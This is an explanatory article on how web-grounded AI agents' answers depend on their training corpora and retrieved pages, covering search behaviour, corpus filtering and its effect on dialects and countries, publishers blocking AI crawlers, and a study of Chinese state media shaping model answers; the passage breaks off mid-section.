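# How the answers of web-grounded AI agents depend on their sources

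## How does a web-grounded agent turn sources into an answer?

A web-grounded agent is a computer system that searches the web, reads pages and uses what it finds to write an answer or make a decision. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both work this way when search is on. At the centre is a language model, a program that learned to write from a very large collection of text, mostly from the web, and that produces its output one word or word fragment at a time. Ordinary code around the model, which engineers call the harness, gives it the user's question, runs the searches it requests and returns the results. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic model as a model plus a harness.

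Web pages can influence an agent's answer at two stages. The model learned from some pages in training, usually months before the question was asked, and the agent may fetch others while it answers. Source dependence is the degree to which the answer would change if those sources were different. The easiest way to see where this dependence comes from is to follow one question through the system. A good example is "Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs?", because economists disagree about it and many websites publish firm opinions on it.

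### Training

The first stage is pretraining. A developer assembles a training corpus, filters out material it considers poor or harmful, and has the model repeatedly predict the next word in a passage. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct word more likely next time. If most passages about the minimum wage in the corpus go on to mention job losses, the model will tend to continue such passages the same way.

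What a model can state from training alone comes from its weights, which do not store the training passages as a library. A card in *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching the public about AI, explains that the model has no lookup strategy of its own, only probabilities, and that a web search happens outside it.

After pretraining alone, a model continues text but does not dependably answer questions. Post-training is further training that shapes how it answers, typically with example answers and rewards for good ones. Developers also use this stage to teach the model to search. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*, the model behind ChatGPT search at its 2024 launch was a version of GPT-4o that the company had post-trained using synthetic data (text that models generate). *AdaSearch* (2025) uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to balance search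 against the model's own knowledge. One of its prompts has the model reason step by step about whether it knows enough to answer, then output "yes" or "no".

### From the question to a cited answer

When the minimum-wage question arrives, the model first decides whether to search. The documentation for Anthropic's *Web search tool* lists recent events, current prices and changing facts about organisations as reasons for Claude to search, and established facts, mathematics and creative writing as reasons to answer directly. The minimum-wage question partly fits both lists, because the textbook theory is stable but the latest research keeps changing. Developers can also write instructions that make the model more or less likely to search.

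Models differ widely in how often they search the web. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on the same 1,000 user prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. To find out how much of this difference came from the harness, the researchers gave o4-mini, another OpenAI model, the search instructions of GPT-5.3-chat. It then searched for 478 prompts, down from 634 under its own instructions but still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat, so most of the difference seems to lie in the models.

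Searching did not reliably improve answers. Amani and colleagues used another language model as a judge to score the answers out of five. For the prompts on which GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, its factuality score was 3.50 with search and 2.81 with search disabled. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower with search, 3.29 against 3.41. The gain for GPT-5.3-chat is large enough to take seriously, but the loss for Claude is harder to interpret because the judge's factuality scores came within one point of human scores in only 67% of a small sample.

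Most agents that search rewrite the user's question into queries, though the simplest products skip this step. In one mode of Microsoft's *Web search*, the model forwards the user's words directly and grounds its response in the top-ranked sources. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher asking for the latest on drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT might send a search provider "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after looking at the results, "CHS-114 conference 2025". It can also use saved memories and location in the query, so when a vegan in San Francisco asks about nearby restaurants, it may search for vegan ones.

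This rewriting can change which pages the agent finds. "Minimum wage job losses" and "minimum wage employment effects" are both fair ways to shorten the example question, but they will probably bring back different pages. Amani and colleagues, who also studied conversation records donated by 613 users, found that nearly 80% of user prompts had more than 20 terms while almost all queries had fewer than 10 to 15, so a query usually has to leave out part of the prompt. They also found that later queries increasingly used words from earlier results, so the pages an agent finds first help determine which ones it finds next.

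A search engine then returns a ranked list. Language models do not index the web themselves and often rely on the interfaces of existing search engines (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Web search in Latin America*), so they can inherit whatever those rankings favour. In the donated conversations, the lists were short, averaging about 14 addresses per query on ChatGPT, 9 on Claude and Grok, and 5 on DeepSeek.

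Retrieving a result and reading it are separate steps. According to OpenAI's *Web search* documentation, the company's reasoning models can run a search, open a page, and find something within a page. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write code that filters the results before they reach the context window, the text available to the model as it writes. Larger "deep research" systems split up the work. In the design described in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), an orchestrator plans the tasks, readers extract information from documents, an aggregator condenses the extracts into mini-reports, and a writer composes the final text from those. A caveat in the original page reaches the user only if the reader, the aggregator, and the writer all keep it.

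Finally, the model composes the answer and attaches citations. In a very simple example from Anthropic's documentation, the model is asked when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born, searches for "claude shannon birth date", finds a Wikipedia page, and writes a sentence with the date and a link. The minimum-wage answer would draw on several pages and on knowledge in the model's weights, and its citations would show only some of these sources. OpenAI notes that models often consult more pages than they cite. When Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims, they found that upwards of 15% to 20% had no support in any page the search had returned. Those claims presumably came from the weights, though nobody can observe that directly.

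### Where sources act, and what they can pass on

Sources affect the answer during training, search and reading. In training, the corpus shapes the model's weights. In search, the pages the model gets depend on whether the agent searches, what query it uses and how the results are ranked. In reading, the model weighs those pages against each other and against what it learned in training.

Inherited bias is a gap, framing or slant in an answer that comes from its sources. A gap is something true or relevant that the answer leaves out because the sources do. Local reporting is a likely example. Kerche and colleagues ran searches about 1,901 events in nine Latin American countries. Only 41.3% of the news that search engines returned to local users was domestic, and the share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower for language models. They counted sources, not missing facts, but a search that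 returns none of a Peruvian newspaper's pages cannot supply a detail that only that newspaper printed.

Framing is the choice of words, emphasis and context in which facts appear. One article on a minimum-wage rise may open with a café that closed and another with a cleaner who can now pay the rent, and every fact in both may be correct. Slant is a consistent lean towards one side, through framing, selection or both. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) pairs the statement that a higher minimum wage improves the living standards of low-income workers with the statement that it causes job losses and hinders small businesses. A system that picks the same side on many such questions has a slant, even if each choice is defensible.

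Source preference is a model's own tendency to favour information because of the name attached to it, even when the content is equivalent. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested for it by giving models two news stories with the same meaning, attributed to different outlets, and asking which had the higher journalistic standards. A model without this preference should not consistently favour any outlet.

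### The dependence as a formula

Fetching documents for a model to read while it answers is retrieval, and the combination of the two is retrieval-augmented generation. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system had a retriever, which scored passages from a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words, and a generator, which wrote the answer. It considered only a set number of the best-scoring passages, worked out how likely each answer was given each passage, and added up the results in proportion to the retriever's scores. The same idea, with whole sets of sources in place of single passages, describes a web-grounded agent:

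P(answer | question) = Σ_S P(S | question) × P(answer | question, S, weights)

P stands for probability and the upright bar for "given". The left side is the chance that the agent gives a particular answer to a particular question. S is one set of sources that the agent might read. P(S | question) is the chance that search delivers that set, and it covers everything from the decision to search to the pages opened. The last term covers reading, and is the chance that the model gives that answer once it has the set. The sign Σ_S means to multiply these two probabilities for every possible set and add up the results.

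On any one run, the agent gets one set of sources and writes one answer. The sum in the formula describes what would happen if many people asked the same thing. The system of Lewis and colleagues computed this sum, but the agent does not. The possible sets include the empty set, for runs without a search. Across the 1,000 prompts of Amani and colleagues, GPT-5.3-chat answered without searching 86% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 17.5% of the time.

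S also includes the order of the documents. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) varied which side's documents appeared at each rank and found that the influence of a rank differed from model to model. Some ranks had a negative weight, so a document there pushed the answers toward the other side.

The weights depend on the training corpus and on post-training. They appear only in the last term, but the same model often decides whether to search and writes the queries, so training also affects P(S | question). The model can still use knowledge stored in its weights after it retrieves documents. On one set of test questions, when none of the retrieved documents contained the right answer, the system of Lewis and colleagues still gave it 11.8% of the time.

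To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose search returns one of two sets of pages on the minimum wage, A or B. The model answers "yes, it reduces employment" 90% of the time after reading A and 30% of the time after reading B. If search returns A on 80% of runs and B on the rest, the model answers "yes" 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time. If search returns A and B equally often, the same model answers "yes" 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of the time.

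The drop of 18 points is the change in search (30 points) multiplied by the difference in reading (60 points). Both have to be above zero for the retrieved pages to matter. If the model had said "yes" 70% of the time after reading either set, its answer would not depend on the retrieved sources, and the figure would stay the same however often search returned A. The 70% might still be due entirely to the training corpus.

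Outside content can change a model's decisions even when it gives no reason to change them. *Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared decisions on the same tasks with and without such content. The shifts reached nearly 50 percentage points in some closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private.

### Why a biased answer does not reveal where the bias entered

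Three different agents could produce the hypothetical 78% "yes" rate. The first has a lopsided search, as described above. The second has an even-handed search, but its model answers "yes" 90% of the time after set A and 66% after set B. The third never searches, and its weights alone yield "yes" 78% of the time. A user who sees only the answers cannot tell these agents apart, yet a fairer ranking would help with the lopsided search and do nothing for the agent that never searches.

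Biases at different stages can also offset or reinforce each other. Kim and colleagues scored political lean from −1 (always the liberal option) to 1 (always the conservative one), first for each model alone and then for the same model with one retrieved document. The retriever scored −0.43. Retrieval made Llama 3.1 8B more balanced, moving it from −0.85 to −0.50, but made Gemma 2 9B less balanced, moving it from −0.14 to −0.25, with the same retriever and document collection. These were forced choices between two options with a single document each, which is very different from an agent reading twenty pages, but more pages would hardly make it easier to trace how the biases combine.

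Even a simple factual answer may not show whether the model took it from a document or already knew it. In *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026), models asked for the capital of France answered "Paris" whether the accompanying document stated the fact or was irrelevant. Asking the model where its answer came from helps only partly. In these simple cases the models usually labelled the source correctly, but the researchers could reverse the label by altering the model's stored internal state, without changing the answer or the document. They do not claim that such reports are reliable in general.

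Finding the point of entry requires an experiment that changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed, such as giving the same model the same question with different pages, or giving a different model the same question and pages. The simplest such test is to switch search off, which shows what the model answers from its weights alone when S is empty, but not how it would treat a page if it had one to read.

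## Whose writing is in the training data, and what do the answers leave out?

A model's training corpus is a small, uneven selection from the web, which is an uneven record of what people know. Most developers do not publish their corpora, so most of the evidence comes from a few that researchers can download and search.

### From a web crawl to a corpus

Most open corpora start with data from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies billions of web pages and shares them for free. Its crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, produces a new snapshot about once a month. Some writing is missing before any filter runs, because it was never put online, sits behind a login or is on a site that blocks the crawler.

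Google researchers built an influential early corpus, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), from the April 2019 snapshot. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) traced where its pages came from in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. Of 175,000 sampled addresses, 51.3% led to servers in the United States. India, which has the second-largest English-speaking population in the world, had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many. These figures probably exaggerate the gap, since an Indian newspaper can rent a server in Virginia, but a great many Nigerian sites would have to be on foreign servers to close it.

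Next, a program estimates the language of each page, and the developer keeps pages in the languages the model is meant to learn. C4's makers kept a page only if its estimated probability of being English was at least 0.99. FineWeb, a newer corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), has a threshold of 0.65, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). The web pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) keeps only pages that score high for English or Chinese. These filters are meant to remove pages in other languages, such as Swahili, but they also remove some English pages by mistake. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language detection is unreliable for minority dialects and for languages with little text online, so this step tends to remove them.

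The same text often appears at many web addresses, and developers usually keep one copy. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that removing near-duplicates cut one English collection from Common Crawl by 80%. This step removes few ideas completely, but it changes their relative weight. A news agency story that 300 newspapers printed now counts once, the same as a blog post that nobody copied. The makers of that collection worried about losing valuable text, so they gave documents extra weight in proportion to the number of copies. That restores the advantage of the agency story and of anything else that many sites repeat.

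A blocklist is a list of words or websites that disqualify a page. C4's makers removed every page containing any word from a list originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by topic and found that only 31% belonged to largely sexual groups. The rest included pages on medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed, ahead of those that mentioned race or ethnicity.

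They also estimated each page's dialect with a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) that other researchers had trained on tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% for White-aligned English. However, the labels are unreliable. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers to check C4 pages that the same classifier had labelled African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages at the classifier's lowest confidence level and in only 23% at its highest. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms or musicians' names, so the 42% partly reflects the removal of hip hop-related web clutter rather than writing in the dialect.

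The same word list still flags some groups more often than others on newer pages. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran it and three other filters on sentences from a later Common Crawl snapshot. Among the sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the word list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people, as well as 61.4% of those that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. These percentages would be much lower for ordinary web text. Two linguistics students who read 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, although the researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

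### What counts as quality

After the blocklist, many developers apply a quality classifier, which scores each page by how closely it resembles examples of good text. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the examples were Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt that filter from its published description and scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers are useful here because they cover similar subjects and can be linked by ZIP code to data on local incomes and education.

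Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, though each effect was modest when the researchers held the others constant. A doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of 1 percentage point in the average score, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among the opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by about 5 points, which would put first-person accounts from any kind of school at a disadvantage.

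The filter did not distinguish reliable from unreliable journalism. Gururangan and colleagues used it to score 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and found no difference between the two sets of scores. This is unsurprising, because the filter is a classifier that works from words and short phrases, and a false news report can use the same vocabulary as a true one.

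Later filters define quality differently. The makers of FineWeb-Edu had a language model rate the educational value of sample pages, trained a classifier on those ratings and kept 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Deas and colleagues estimated that African American Language made up 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, compared with 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, a corpus with relatively little filtering. Most of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to keep mainstream White English than African American Language. An educational filter works as intended when it removes casual talk, but the remaining training text contains very little of the language that many people speak.

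### How uneven filtering shrinks a small group

A filter can shrink a group's share of the corpus even if it removes most of everyone else's writing too. Take an invented collection of 1,000 documents, of which group B wrote 100. A filter keeps half of the other 900 documents, which leaves 450, and a fifth of B's, which leaves 20. B's share has fallen from 10% to 20 out of 470, or about 4.3%. The general rule is:

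new share = s × k / (s × k + 1 − s)

Here s is B's old share and k is B's survival rate divided by everyone else's, in this case 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. A filter changes B's share only through this ratio, so one that discards 90% of all documents leaves B's share at 10% if the survival rate is the same for everyone. Filters also compound, so a second one with the same survival rates as the first would leave B with 4 documents out of 229, or 1.7%.

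The C4 blocklist fits this rule. It kept 58% of pages labelled African American English and 93.8% of those labelled White-aligned English, so k is about 0.62. Deas and colleagues put the African American share at 0.11% of documents without the blocklist and 0.07% with it, as the formula predicts. Both studies relied on the same doubtful classifier, so the match doesn't show how accurate the labels are. The blocklist was probably not the main cause of the shortage, because the share was already tiny before it ran. The earlier steps and the make-up of the web must account for most of it.

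### A corpus with a published recipe

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents a recent corpus, Dolma 3, from start to finish. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, built it for its open models. The web portion began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, up to the end of 2024.

| Step | Web documents left | What goes |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 252.6 billion | Nothing yet |
| Rules and language detection | 38.8 billion | Spam, adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages without English |
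| Exact duplicates | 12.8 billion | Identical copies |
| Near-duplicates | 9.8 billion | All but the most recent of each set of similar pages |
| Repeated passages | 9.7 billion | Mostly boilerplate inside pages |
| Quality and topic selection | 3.15 billion | Pages with low scores or in topics with less weight |

About one document in 80 reached the final mix. Much of the rest was spam or repetition, so that fraction doesn't measure how much knowledge was lost. But the first filter removed every page without English text.

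The last step leaves the most room for judgement. The developers sorted the pages into 24 topics and used a classifier to score each page's quality. They trained it on good examples from chatbot conversations, instructions and simple explanations by Reddit users, and on bad examples sampled from general web text. A page therefore scores well if it resembles a helpful answer, whereas for GPT-3 a good page was one that resembled an encyclopaedia, a book or a popular link. Gururangan and colleagues' findings about school newspapers may not apply to this classifier.

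The developers set the weight of each topic by training many tiny models on different mixtures, testing them on benchmarks and calculating which mixture would do best. They chose the benchmarks mainly to cover science, medicine, mathematics and programming, and the winning mixture gave much more weight to science and software than those subjects have on the web. Subjects outside the benchmarks had no such advantage. Within each topic, the pages with the highest scores could appear up to seven times.

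Web pages supplied 76.1% of Dolma 3's final 5.9 trillion tokens, academic PDFs 13.6% and computer code 6.9%. Mathematics and reference works made up the rest. Other developers choose differently, and a Chinese crawl will also pick up state-scripted news. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors argued in 2021 that a very large corpus is not necessarily diverse. Dolma 3 supports their argument to the extent that its makers deliberately narrowed it.

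### Publishers that refuse AI crawlers

The Allen Institute's crawler for academic PDFs obeyed robots.txt, a public file that lists which crawlers a website does not want and which pages they should avoid. Crawlers can ignore the file, but the major AI crawlers generally follow it. Many publishers now use it to keep their work out of AI training, and reliable publishers do so far more often than unreliable ones.

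Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a working robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites completely disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and the misinformation sites named fewer than one. In archived copies of the files, the reputable share rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025, while the misinformation share rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

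Common Crawl's own crawler, CCBot, matters most for open corpora. In May 2025, 48% of the reputable sites refused it, compared with 3% of the misinformation sites. In a hypothetical crawl of 1,000 news sites, 800 reputable and 200 misinformation, these measured rates would leave 416 reputable sites and 194 misinformation sites if CCBot complied with every refusal. The share of misinformation sites would rise from 20% to 32%. A quality filter like GPT-3's would not correct the shift, since it gave both kinds of news the same scores.

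The real effect on training data is probably smaller than this. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any training set. Common Crawl's older snapshots can still contain pages saved before a publisher refused, and a developer can pay a publisher for its articles. Some sites also block crawlers directly, regardless of the rules in their robots.txt files. When the researchers sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked them. For a second Anthropic crawler, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Hardly any of the misinformation sites that blocked both crawlers had a matching rule in robots.txt, so they may have been using a general anti-bot service. The robots.txt rules alone therefore overstate how open misinformation sites are to crawlers.

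Refusals can also affect what an agent reads while answering. By May 2025, 45% of the reputable sites refused ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses to open pages during a conversation.

Some developers avoid the dispute by training only on text they clearly have the right to use. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an eight-terabyte corpus of public-domain and openly licensed material. This approach respects publishers' wishes, but few newspapers license their articles openly, so a model trained on the corpus would presumably learn even less from current journalism.

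### How many different claims do models make?

A model trained on a lopsided corpus could still draw on the rarer material, so its answers need not be lopsided too. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the range of what models write. They tested 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025, from OpenAI and from the open Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The paper was accepted at EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing, according to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026).

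The researchers chose 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, and put each into 200 realistic prompts, such as a request for an essay. This gave 1.7 million responses, which a language model split into 70 million individual claims. To count distinct claims, the researchers treated two claims as the same if each implied the other. A smaller model trained to recognise implication made that judgement. Software that compares wording would rate "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its denial as nearly identical, but neither implies the other, so they count as two claims.

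A simple count of distinct claims would treat one that appears in every answer the same as one that appears once in a thousand. The researchers therefore used a measure that ecologists apply to species, Hill-Shannon diversity:

D = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Here p_i is the proportion of all claims that express meaning i, ln is the natural logarithm and exp is its inverse. If a model makes four claims equally often, D is 4. If one of the four takes up 70% of its output and the others 10% each, D drops to about 2.6, so the output is about as varied as 2.6 equally common claims. Samples must also cover a similar share of each model's range to be comparable, and this takes a larger sample when a model makes many rare claims. The researchers used the number of claims that appeared only once or twice to estimate how much of each model's range they had captured, then trimmed the samples to the same estimated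 level of coverage.

For comparison, they applied the same procedure to the top 40 Google results for each topic. Every model's answers were less diverse than the search results. GPT-5 had the highest average score of any model, at 2,621, which was 15.7% below the search average of 3,110. The true gap is probably larger, because there were too few search results to show their full range. But scores had risen with successive releases in every model family except Qwen, and they rose most with Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Models released since August 2025 may have narrowed the gap further.

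Retrieval raised diversity by 70%, from about 940 to about 1,600, averaged over the models. The researchers gave each model extracts of up to 1,000 tokens from the top 20 search results. An agent that reads whole pages might gain more, but they did not test one.

A higher score is not always better, because the measure counts false and trivial claims the same as true and important ones, and forty web pages are likely to contain many false or trivial claims. Few people would read forty pages to learn what democracy is, so the result is more informative about a whole population of users than about one person. If thousands of people ask models about a topic, they will collectively see fewer different claims than if they had all read about it on the web.

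### Which countries lose out?

Of the 155 topics, 125 concerned people or events from 12 countries, such as the Tigray War for Ethiopia and the Dreyfus affair for France. When the models answered from their weights alone, diversity was similar for most countries, and Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil scored higher than the rest. The models therefore did not produce shorter lists of claims about countries with less text written about them.

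Retrieval then widened the differences, as topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained more from it than topics from the other countries. Each group's gain correlated strongly (0.73) with the diversity of its search results, though Wright and colleagues had only 13 groups to compare. They ran their searches from the United States, which may have limited what they found about other places. Kerche and colleagues found that in Latin America, models retrieved even less domestic news than ordinary search did, which points to the same weakness.

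To examine whose account of a country the models give, Wright and colleagues matched the models' claims about eight countries to Wikipedia articles on the same topics in English and in the local language. For five countries, the answers covered a significantly wider range of claims from the English articles than from the local ones. For the other three, the difference was not significant. Claims about American topics matched Wikipedia better than claims about any other country.

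So someone who asks in English about a Brazilian political scandal will tend to get the version that English-speaking editors wrote. Part of the difference may come from the articles themselves, since a longer English article contains more claims to match. The study could also miss the worst cases, because the researchers chose only topics with a reasonably good article on English Wikipedia, which excluded events that English speakers had barely noticed.

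### Missing text and unused knowledge

A model can leave something out of an answer because its training data contained too little text about it, or because the model learned it but does not mention it.

Some subjects are plausibly underrepresented on the Romanian web. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) compared a large Romanian corpus with its English counterpart and found that the Romanian one had notably little science, mathematics and technology, and too much about finance and food. A model trained only on the Romanian text would have less science to learn, and rewording a question would not make up for that.

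Other evidence suggests that models have knowledge they do not use. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) tested leading models in two domains where many answers are valid, and found that the models often returned to a small set of standard ones. Wright and colleagues found that large models made a narrower range of claims than small ones, with medium-sized models in between. Developers usually train the sizes within a family on much the same text, so missing text cannot easily explain the difference. The researchers suspect that large models memorise more and therefore repeat the same familiar claims. Another possible explanation is that small models make more mistakes, each of which counts as a distinct claim.

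Some omissions come from guardrails, separate models that check prompts and answers and block those they classify as unsafe. Stranisci and colleagues ran three guardrails on the same flagged sentences as the filters. Meta's Llama-Guard marked 38.1% of the sentences mentioning transgender people as unsafe, compared with 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. When a guardrail blocks an answer, the model may already have written the missing information.

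The Wikipedia comparison could mean that the models never learned what the Portuguese article says, or that they learned it in Portuguese but do not use it in English. All the prompts were in English, so the results fit both explanations. Repeating the study in the local languages would help distinguish them.

Follow-up questions can test more directly why a model omitted a particular point. For example, a model might answer whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment without mentioning monopsony, where a few employers dominate a labour market and can keep wages low. Economic theory implies that a minimum wage can increase employment under these conditions. If the model explains this correctly when a user asks about monopsony, the knowledge was in its weights, and a better prompt could have brought it out. If it can't, the corpus probably had too little on the subject, and the model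 will need to read a page about it. Because naming monopsony reveals part of the answer, it is better to first ask for every mechanism that economists have proposed and see whether monopsony appears.

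## Does the slant of the sources pass into the model?

Training corpora can be slanted as well as incomplete. State-owned news outlets often keep their articles free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for theirs or block AI crawlers, so a web crawl can include a lot of text that reflects a government's point of view. A model trained on that crawl might reproduce that view unless the rest of the corpus or post-training counteracts it.

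The most thorough test so far is *State media control influences large language models* by Waight, Yang and colleagues, published in *Nature* in May 2026. It reports six linked studies of state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government has scripted or selected for publication. Five of the studies cover China and one covers 37 other countries. China was a good place to start because some of the team had already traced 530,694 articles in party and commercial newspapers to scripts from the central government. The researchers added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They acknowledge that no single study is decisive.

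### State news in the training data

In study 1, the researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus drawn from Common Crawl, for pages that shared long stretches of text with either collection. They broke each document into runs of five words and counted a page as a match if enough of its runs also appeared in a state-coordinated article. To check the threshold, two research assistants read sample pairs that only just passed it. One judged that 85.6% of these pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

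About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese pages matched, or 1.64%. The rate was higher among pages that named political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword, while pages about soccer or the weather stayed close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. Most of the text had evidently spread to other websites before the crawler found it, so a developer could not remove it just by blocking official news sites.

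*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article for general readers, reports that state news is 41 times as common in such a corpus as Chinese-language Wikipedia. The comparison is uneven because it counts any page that shares text with state news but, for Wikipedia, only pages on its own site. When the researchers also searched for copied Wikipedia text, the ratio fell to 12, which is still high.

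A match shows that a page shares a passage with one of the two collections but reveals little about the rest of the page. Many matching pages were jumbles of unrelated items, and a page that quoted an official statement to mock it could match too. The count also misses much of what the Chinese state publishes, because the collections hold only part of it. It cannot detect censorship, because censorship removes text.

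The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude do not publish their training data, so study 2 tested their models for memorised text. The researchers picked the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending. Five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as many as from a comparison set of common web phrases.

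Official prose is formulaic, so a model might guess an ending it had never seen. To check this, the researchers counted how many different endings followed each opening in CulturaX. They found that 44% of the ordinary openings had only one ending, compared with 6.5% of the state ones, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess. The models had very probably seen them in training. But the researchers chose the phrases most likely to be memorized, so the completion rate does not measure how much state news the corpora contain. It also does not show any effect on a model's other answers.

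### What happens when a model learns from more of it?

In the Study 3 experiment, training a large model from scratch several times would have cost too much, so Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, a small open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news from the state-controlled press, another on unscripted news from the same press, and a third on random CulturaX pages without state-coordinated text. All three then received the same post-training, almost entirely in English, so any difference between them had to come from the added documents.

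The researchers needed all three sets of text to separate the possible causes. If they had used only scripted news and the answers had become more favorable to the Chinese government, the cause could have been the scripts, exposure to state-controlled political news in general, or just more Chinese text. The random web pages show the effect of more Chinese text alone. The unscripted news adds newspaper style, political subjects and ordinary state control, so only the further difference between unscripted and scripted news can be due to the scripts. Even that difference may partly reflect subject matter, because the researchers matched the two sets of articles by year, length and very broad topics, such as business and finance.

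Each version answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer of the original Llama model, which had received the same post-training but no extra documents. If the added documents made no difference, a version would win about half the comparisons. A version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles won almost 80%. Unscripted news and random web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

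The change could be large. The original model's answer to "Is China an autocracy?" was that "China is an autocratic country". Training on 64,000 scripted articles changed the answer to "China is a democratic country". Training on unscripted news instead produced the answer that China was not autocratic but had a hybrid system, while the version trained on web pages still gave the answer that China was autocratic.

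The general pattern comes from all 144 questions, and single answers can depart from it. In another published example, the question was whether local elections in China are fair and just. The original model answered that they were, to a certain extent. The version trained on scripted news answered yes without that qualification, but so did the version trained on random web pages, which added that China has a multi-party system. The version trained on unscripted news gave the most critical answer of the four, with complaints about unfair rules and government influence.

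A win rate does not measure the size of a change. A model that became slightly more favourable on every question could win 100% of its comparisons, and one that changed completely on a few questions could stay near 50%. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and scripted news again had the largest effect.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect the same articles would have in ordinary training. The model was trained on them last, and text that comes later in training tends to influence models more. Llama 2 had also been trained on very little other Chinese text, which might have offset them. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. So state news can make a model more favourable to the state, but study 3 does not show how much it has done so in ChatGPT or Claude.

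### The same question in Chinese and English

The added articles changed the small model's answers in Chinese more than its answers in English. Among other languages, the effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose writing overlaps most with the simplified Chinese of the articles. This suggested a way to test commercial models without seeing their training data. Models trained on Chinese state media should give answers more favorable to China's government when asked about it in Chinese.

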